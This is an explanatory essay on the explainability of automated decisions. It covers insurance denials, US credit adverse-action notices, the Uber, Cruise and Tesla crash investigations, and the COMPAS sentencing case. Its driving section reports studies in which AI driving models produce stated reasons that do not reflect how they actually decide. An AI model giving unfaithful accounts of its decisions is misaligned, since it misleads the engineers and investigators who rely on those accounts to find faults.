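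- **Arizona:** Since July 2026, a medical director has to review each such refusal personally and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

These laws leave large gaps. States generally cannot regulate coverage decisions in private Medicare plans, so the California law would not have protected the patients in the UnitedHealth case. A 2024 federal rule requires those plans to consider each patient's circumstances. Many large employers pay for their workers' healthcare themselves, and federal law exempts their plans from state insurance laws too.

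A doctor's signature is also weak protection if the doctor doesn't look at the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months using a program that compared diagnoses with approved tests. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed the report, and patients have sued. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment followed bad advice even though they had the patient's history, test results and X-ray, so a reviewer who looks at none of these is unlikely to do better.

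When insurers refuse a request, they generally have to give a reason that the patient can answer. Patients can appeal, but few do. According to the health research group KFF, patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the requests for advance approval that private Medicare plans refused in 2023, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they appealed. The figures cover every refusal, whether or not software was involved.

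## In finance, what must a lender tell a person it refuses?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in American lending by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. In 1976 Congress added a duty to give reasons for refusing credit, which is probably the oldest working duty to explain individual decisions on a large scale. Congress hoped that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less. It also wanted refused applicants to learn how to improve their chances, or to correct a lender that had acted on wrong information.

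### What the notice has to contain

Under Regulation B, the federal rules that implement ECOA, a refusal is an "adverse action". The term also covers closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can either give its reasons in the adverse action notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

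The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, also publishes official comments on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually used, even if they seem odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the notice must mention it. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted. It can list "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

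The comments also cover decisions that a model and an employee make together. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from the employee's review. If her score falls between passing and failing and an employee refuses her after a closer look, the reasons must come from both stages. Nobody has to decide whether the human involvement was "meaningful", as is often necessary under European law.

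A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, applies when the lender used a report from another company, usually a credit bureau. The lender must name that company. According to Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Adverse Action Notice*, the applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute its contents. A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender must still give its reasons for the refusal, because these factors explain only the score. An applicant with an excellent score can be refused because her income is too low.

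A refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the data behind the refusal, such as her rental history (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

The two laws together help the applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payment. She learns from the notice that the lender refused her because of late payments, and from the free report which payment it was. She can then have the record corrected, but neither law obliges the lender to reconsider, so she may have to apply again.

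### How a score becomes a list of reasons

Traditional credit scores add up points. Each possible answer on each factor is worth a fixed number of points, and the lender approves anyone whose total reaches the pass mark. To select the reasons for a refusal, the lender's software compares the applicant's points for each factor with other people's and lists the factors on which she fell furthest behind. Each factor has a standard phrase, called a reason code.

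Under the official comments, a lender may compare a refused applicant either with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or with all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 180.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 45 | 60 | 15 | 65 | 20 |
| Share of card limits in use | 30 | 34 | 4 | 60 | 30 |
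| Age of oldest account | 35 | 43 | 8 | 45 | 10 |
| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 45 | 0 | 48 | 3 |
| Total | 155 | 182 | 27 | 218 | 63 |

Suppose the lender gives the applicant two reasons, which it may lawfully choose by comparing her either with people who barely passed or with all applicants. Under the first comparison, it will list her payment record and the age of her oldest account. Under the second, it will list her card balances and her payment record. She needs 25 more points, and paying her balances down to the average level would earn her 30, more than any other factor offers. But a lender using the first comparison does not have to mention her balances.

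Shapley values depend on a reference point in the same way, as earlier sections described. When a score adds up points, a factor's shortfall from the average for all applicants is its Shapley value with the sign reversed. Lenders were computing these values decades before the method was called SHAP.

Listing more reasons reduces the problem, but with hundreds of inputs, a limit of about four still leaves out nearly everything.

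### When the model no longer adds up points

In a complex model, an input may not add a fixed number of points to the score, because its effect depends on the other inputs. A lender can estimate how much each input contributed to an applicant's score with a method like SHAP, group related inputs under one reason code, and give the applicant the codes whose inputs lowered the score most.

How a lender groups inputs can also change which reason comes first. Suppose ten inputs about card balances each lower the score by 2 points, and one input about missed payments lowers it by 8. Missed payments come first if the lender lists every input separately, but if it groups the balance inputs under one code, they total 20 points and come first instead. Grouping usually makes the notice more sensible, since ten nearly identical reasons would be useless, but someone at the lender has to decide which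 inputs belong together.

The official comments allow any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two comparisons. That test is hard to apply to a model that doesn't assign points. In 2020, the CFPB acknowledged that its examples dated from 1982 and that it might be unclear how they apply to AI models (RegReport, *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA*, 2020).

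### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB took a firmer line in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular addressed to the authorities that enforce lending law. It told them that lenders have the same duty to give specific reasons whatever technology they use. Not understanding its own model is no defence for a lender, and it may not use the model if it cannot give accurate reasons. A footnote adds that lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate the model, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

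The CFPB issued a second circular in September 2023. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), lenders using AI cannot, in many circumstances, rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. For example, a lender that refuses someone because of his profession should not tick "insufficient income" as the nearest match. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

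The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with other guidance documents, nearly 70 in total. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026 in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

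The trade article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) gives a different account of what happened next, describing a new circular of 5 May 2026 with much the same content as the one from 2022. No such document appears in the CFPB's *Recent updates* as of early December, so a lender would be unwise to rely on the article, although the list may not cover every kind of publication.

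Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons despite the withdrawal, because that requirement is in ECOA, Regulation B and the official comments, all of which remain in force. According to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*, circulars impose no legal requirements on companies. The notice withdrawing them contained no objection to their interpretation of the law. Other bank regulators can enforce the requirement, and refused applicants can sue. But lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the rule applies to opaque models, and they have less reason to fear the CFPB.

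The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three changes listed in its *12 CFR Part 1002* affects notices. The agency declared that ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two groups of plaintiffs have challenged it in court, the second on 29 October.

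The change to the disparate impact rule could make an honest notice less useful. Suppose applicants learn that a lender penalises people who work for a certain kind of employer, a factor that excludes many more black applicants than white ones and barely predicts repayment. Under the old rule, they could have challenged the factor because of its effects. If the new rule survives, they would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate.

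The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, recently gave its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The campaign group Better Markets complains that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will go further than federal law by requiring banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The data may help an applicant find a clerical error more than a list of four reasons would. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

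### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card, Apple's credit card with the bank Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Customer service staff could tell Hansson only that an algorithm had set the limits. Many people suspected sex discrimination, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry.

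The department's report of March 2021 found no unlawful discrimination. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found that men and women with similar credit records had received similar results. A bank assesses each spouse's own record, so their credit limits can differ when, for example, one holds the mortgage and the cards and the other is only an authorised user. Many of the couples had assumed that sharing their money entitled them to equal limits.

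Goldman gave the department lawful reasons for the decisions customers had complained about, such as income, debts and missed payments. The customers had not received these explanations. The department criticised the poor customer service and lack of transparency, which had damaged trust in the card.

Regulation B probably gave Hansson's wife no right to be told the reasons for her credit limit. Someone who gets a card without having asked for a particular limit has not been refused anything, so a disappointing limit usually doesn't count as an adverse action.

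The statistical finding shows only that the bank treated men and women with similar credit records alike. It can't show whether those records are fair to a woman who spent years paying bills on accounts in her husband's name.

### Is an opaque model necessary?

FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, ran a competition with Google and several universities in 2018. It released anonymised data on 10,459 applicants for home equity credit lines, with 23 inputs for each. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain their model. The organisers expected them to build an opaque model first and explain it afterwards.

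Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University built an interpretable model. It sorted the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and the use of card limits, computed a small risk score for each and combined the ten scores into one. Each group could serve as a reason code, without a separate method to estimate its contribution. The team reported that the model was as accurate as neural networks, and FICO gave it a special award. An IBM team that reduced the decision to a few short if-then rules won first prize.

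On these data, good models of either kind are right about 70% to 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would be right 52% of the time. The opaque models therefore had little advantage in accuracy. But FICO had already condensed the applicants' histories into 23 inputs, which favours simple models. One of those inputs was itself a risk score from elsewhere, so a refused applicant told that this score was too low would still need to know why it was low.

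Lenders who prefer complex models argue that these models let them approve people whom traditional scores overlook. In 2019 the CFPB published figures from Upstart, an online lender whose model also considered education and work history. The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower. These self-reported results show a possible benefit of richer data and models, but they are a poor argument against notices, since Upstart had to send those too.

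### Do the notices work?

In January 2025, the CFPB reported that its examiners had found credit card models with more than 1,000 inputs, and had told lenders to test whether their methods selected the right reasons for a refusal. Stanford researchers working with the non-profit FinRegLab tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. Some reliably identified inputs that mattered, but none was best on every test. A lender therefore can't assume that the reasons its software produces are accurate, and the applicant has no way to check them.

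There is better evidence that people need the notices. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with an expert's help. A quarter found at least one error that might have affected their score, and about 5% moved into a better risk category after their errors were corrected. People reading a report alone would probably find fewer errors.

It is much less clear whether refused applicants understand the notices or act on them. The closest large experiment involved more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom received reminders that they could look up their credit score. Those who did missed slightly fewer payments, and their scores rose by less than one point on average. Most of these borrowers had not recently been refused a loan, so they had less reason to act than refused applicants do. A lender could test the notices themselves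 by sending randomly chosen applicants different versions and counting how many disputed an error or later got a loan.

Lenders' other objections concern cost, gaming and fraud. Most of the cost comes from building and validating a method for explaining refusals, since each additional notice costs almost nothing. This favours large lenders, though a small lender can avoid much of the work by using a points-based score.

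People do game credit scores. In the 2000s, companies began selling people a place as an authorised user on a stranger's well-kept credit card, so that the stranger's good record would raise the buyer's score. FICO first planned to ignore all authorised users, but this would have hurt people who really did share a spouse's account, so it changed its formula to detect purchased places instead. The factors that matter most are hard to fake, and lenders still rely on FICO scores even though the company publishes the rough weight of each type of information, including 35% for payment history.

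Lenders have the strongest case for withholding details when they suspect fraud, because a criminal could learn from a detailed reason which pattern to avoid. American law already makes some allowance for this. A bank that blocks a single purchase at the till usually owes no adverse action notice, and banks must not reveal that they have reported a customer's suspicious activity to the government. A loan applicant must still get a true reason, but "unable to verify income" can be true without describing how the lender noticed the problem. Vague reasons harm honest people wrongly flagged by a fraud model, because they give them little to dispute.

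### Europe's new rule for consumer credit

The EU's second Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many buy-now-pay-later offers, but not mortgages. Each country has to put it into national law. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her that she can have a human assess her case and explain how to contest the decision. If it based the refusal on a search of a credit database, it must tell her the result, which database it searched and what kinds of data it considered.

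The lender must then explain clearly, if she asks, how it assessed her creditworthiness, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal. These rights apply whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee approve the model's result. They apply more broadly than the GDPR's, even after the SCHUFA judgment extended the GDPR's to scores on which lenders draw strongly.

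An American applicant may learn why she was refused without asking, but the lender can ignore her reply. A European applicant has to ask for the full explanation, and can then insist that the lender review its decision. The lender carries out that review itself and doesn't have to change the decision.

The directive may also matter more to borrowers than Article 86 of the AI Act, because a refused borrower can rely on the directive without waiting until December 2027 to learn whether her bank's scoring model legally counts as high-risk.

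## In driving, who can say why an automated car acted as it did?

An automated car decides in fractions of a second, so any explanation has to come afterwards. That explanation depends on recordings that the company that built the car usually controls, and the injured person may have no connection with the car. In three well-documented cases, from Arizona, California and Florida, the victims were all on foot, and they or their families had to rely on investigators or a lawsuit for answers.

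### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when one of Uber's test cars hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, obtained Uber's data and a playback of what the sensors had detected. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the system did. (Lidar, in the table, is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.)

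| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
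| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the system discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. Without her earlier positions, it couldn't detect that she was moving sideways. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

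At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer steer around her or stop in time. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) needed 19.3²/(2 × 7), or about 27 metres, to stop. Herzberg was roughly 22 metres away.

The car could still have slowed before hitting her, but two design decisions prevented this. Uber worried about false alarms, so after detecting an emergency the system delayed braking for one second to let it check the hazard or the operator take over. It didn't alert the operator during that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and begin to slow gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact.

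Volvo's emergency braking was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

This explanation is unusually good because it identifies the factors and Uber could test it by changing them. The company rewrote its software to keep the tracking history and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

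### The person in the driver's seat

The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She had done so for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her video-streaming account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed she had not used it.

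In a police test at the site, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a person in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have taken nearly ten seconds to cover. The distance is a generous estimate because the officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for, but the NTSB still concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

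The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It rarely checked the videos of its operators, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had ever looked at this operator's.

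The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and American law bars anyone from using its reports in civil suits for damages. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish had already described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), which she first posted online in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over what happened. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation. The newspaper column also titled *Moral crumple zones* groups Uber's operator with the staff of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France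 plane.

The comparison only partly fits her. She could have braked at any moment, and watching the road was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and the NTSB calls her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber could have planned for that, for example by keeping the second crew member. She was still convicted, but the logs put Uber's part in the crash on the public record. If the only evidence had been the video of her looking down, most people would have thought her inattention fully explained the crash.

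### Cruise lets a video "speak for itself"

NTSB investigators worked out what happened from the data Uber gave them. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, gave regulators a video but left out the most important fact.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and drove off. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. According to Cruise, the car's system classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one. It also failed to detect that anyone was under the car, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for Northern California explains in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

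Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) published, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 people. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew of it before Cruise met officials that day, including some who gave the briefings. They planned to play a 45-second video from nine cameras, with the dragging visible in one of the nine panes, and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Journalists saw a shorter clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

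Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They corrected those reports but left the public with a different false impression. Fortune (2024) reported that Quinn Emanuel criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure.

Cruise did send the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, the day after the crash. But its written report that day omitted the dragging, and so did the report it filed ten days after the crash. A regulator could therefore have a complete recording and still receive a false written account of the crash.

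California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators, though it interviewed no regulators and couldn't establish which video California's motor vehicle department had seen. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

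### The Florida verdict and the missing data

The family in the Florida case spent years just trying to get the recording. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo on Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

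After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a "snapshot" of its camera and Autopilot data, which Tesla can turn into an annotated video of what the system detected and planned. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the plaintiffs in one case began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers and that the car had apparently never sent the snapshot. In October 2024, the plaintiffs' experts recovered the snapshot from the car's own computer, along with proof that Tesla had received it after the crash.

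*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that a hacker working with the plaintiffs found the data within minutes. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

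The annotated video shows the system detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead, or 1.9 seconds away at 62 mph, and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, or 1.3 seconds away. The system kept planning a path straight through the parked SUV. Tesla told the jury that the video proved McGee could have reacted if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both claims can be true, so the video could not settle how to divide the blame.

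In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the $243 million award included $200 million in punitive damages, and Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting it in July.

The jury didn't need to know why the software failed to react to a parked SUV. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs' main theories were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Lawyers can argue both points from the system's design. The dispute over the data may still have hurt Tesla, because suggestions that it had deleted evidence came up at trial. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened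 access, and that if a car crashed today, he couldn't extract its data.

### What companies have to record and report

United Nations vehicle rules, which the EU, Britain and Japan apply but the United States does not, require two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder stores physical facts such as speed and braking for the last few seconds before a crash. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane without supervision, adds a log of who was in control. The log must record when the system was switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, when the driver overrode it and when it began an emergency manoeuvre.

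These records would settle McGee's question of whether Autopilot was on. They would not have explained the Tempe crash, because they need not include how the system classified an object or predicted its path. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving, which would also require manufacturers to present a structured argument that their system is safe and report on how it performs in use.

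The United States relies on companies to report crashes. Cruise filed its false report under a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021, which covers crashes where an automated or driver-assistance system was active within the preceding 30 seconds. In 2023, companies had to report a serious crash within a day and update the report after ten days. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, giving companies five days to report serious crashes and no longer requiring them to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system merely because a vehicle needed towing. The report includes a written narrative, but a company can ask NHTSA to keep that part confidential, as Tesla has done, so the public can count the crashes but may not be able to read what happened in them.

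Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in deciding who must answer for an automated car's actions. A company will be responsible for how each authorised car drives. It must supply safety information, and it commits a crime if it withholds that information or gives a false account. Special inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, which removes one moral crumple zone by law. The immunity would not have helped Uber's operator, because it covers only authorised cars, not prototypes that still need a human supervisor. Most of the scheme is not yet in operation, and the government aims to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

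### Can the car give its own reasons?

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's system was modular and saved the results of its stages. One stage detected objects, another classified them, and others predicted their paths and planned the car's movements. Many developers have since moved towards end-to-end systems, in which one network learns to turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Tesla began introducing such a network in 2024. An end-to-end network need not label an object "bicycle", so an investigator may have no wrong label to find.

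Developers can train the network to output labels too, but the part that plans the path may not use them. An investigator who has the sensor data and the right version of the software can also replay the scene with the bicycle removed. If the software plans a different path, the bicycle affected the decision, though the replay won't show what the network identified it as.

Some recent models generate a written explanation before a path. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, described in October 2025 and released in an open version in January 2026, produces a short text linking what it detects to a manoeuvre, such as slowing down because a cyclist is ahead. Nvidia reports that on difficult cases it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. Further training improved the agreement between the text and the path by 37%. The whole process takes about a tenth of a second, in which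 a car at 45 mph travels two metres.

It is useful for an automated car's stated reasons to match its manoeuvres, but a match doesn't show that the reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the car reached its decision. A car that writes "slowing for the cyclist" and slows down might have slowed down anyway for a bend. *More Than Meets the Eye?*, a paper from October 2025, tested whether the reasoning made any difference. The researchers trained driving models to reason in words and then plan, and removed different kinds of information in turn. Planning scores fell only slightly without the reasoning, but sharply without the data on the car's own motion and route. The models had apparently learned to plan from those data and to write plausible reasons to accompany the plans.

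Another 2025 study, *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 models that answer questions about road scenes. The models often gave plausible answers even when the image had been removed. Researchers have found similar gaps in the reasons that language models give generally, but in driving a false reason could lead engineers to look for the wrong fault. Companies should still save these explanations, which take up almost no space, as long as they also save the sensor data needed to check them.

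### Explanations or crash rates?

Perhaps explanations don't matter much if the cars crash less than people do. A 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis should care more about that figure than about an explanation of any one crash. The result would be more convincing from independent researchers, but the choice of comparison alone is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

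Deaths are harder to measure because they are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same rate, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−1.09n/100,000,000). That chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A company that changes its software every few weeks would also have to argue that the miles driven on earlier versions still count.

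Before the Tempe crash, Uber had no such evidence, and the figures it did have were misleading. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. They had been in 37 crashes and other incidents since September 2016, and in 33 of these another vehicle had run into Uber's. A regulator who saw only those numbers might have thought other drivers were the main danger, but would have found the fault without waiting for a crash by asking how the software predicted the path of somebody crossing mid-block. Cruise's figures were even better, since its cars had driven over five million miles before the first injury to a pedestrian, but they did not show that a car might pull over with a person underneath it.

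A bystander can sometimes be compensated without either kind of evidence. Under a 2018 British law, when an insured car that is driving itself causes an accident, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect or obtain the car's data. The insurer does need the data to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it has more lawyers and engineers than the Benavides family had.

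## In security, what can be explained when the system is secret?

The plaintiffs in the Florida crash eventually recovered Tesla's data, and a judge made the company pay for the search. Someone the state has imprisoned or barred from flying will find it harder to get records, because the state holds them and can often lawfully refuse to release them. Sometimes the state doesn't know the reasons for the decision either, because it bought the system from a company that keeps the formula secret.

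### Sentenced with a secret formula

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the program whose error rates ProPublica measured in Florida. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

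Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, would not disclose how it weighted the factors, so he couldn't check whether the judge had relied on accurate information. The scores described groups of offenders, while he had a right to an individual sentence. The scores also took his sex into account.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected all three. Earlier rulings had barred courts from sentencing people on information they had no chance to deny or explain, but the justices thought Loomis did have that chance. He saw the same scores as the sentencing judge. The report also listed 21 questions and answers about him, including 12 earlier arrests, so he could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other facts made the scores unreliable.

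This is a fair reply about errors in the file, but not about errors in the formula. If Loomis had had only six arrests, he could have said so, but he couldn't have shown whether the correction would have lowered his score from high to medium. The argument about sex shows how little anyone in the courtroom knew about the formula. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, and the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The court never found out which was true, but still held that the use of sex made the scores more accurate.

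It did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report containing a score has to carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has refused to reveal how it weights the factors or calculates the scores.
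- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classes minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its purpose was to help the prison service with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

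A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that, all else being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely whatever the instructions are. The judge must also have independent reasons that are enough to support the sentence, so the score adds nothing if the judge follows the rule. In this case the sentencing judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged such a sentence.

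Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it. Her opinion also cites a study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that holds generally, Wisconsin could have used a short formula instead. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

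### The no-fly list

In Loomis's case, a company kept its scoring method secret, but he at least knew his score. For years, the American government would not confirm to people that they were on its no-fly list. Officials choose the names, and software checks every passenger against the list.

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was put on the US no-fly list in 2004 because an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She sued, and the government resisted for years, partly by claiming state secrets. The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. Like the refused loan applicant, Ibrahim was harmed by a clerical error, but no one would let her see her file.

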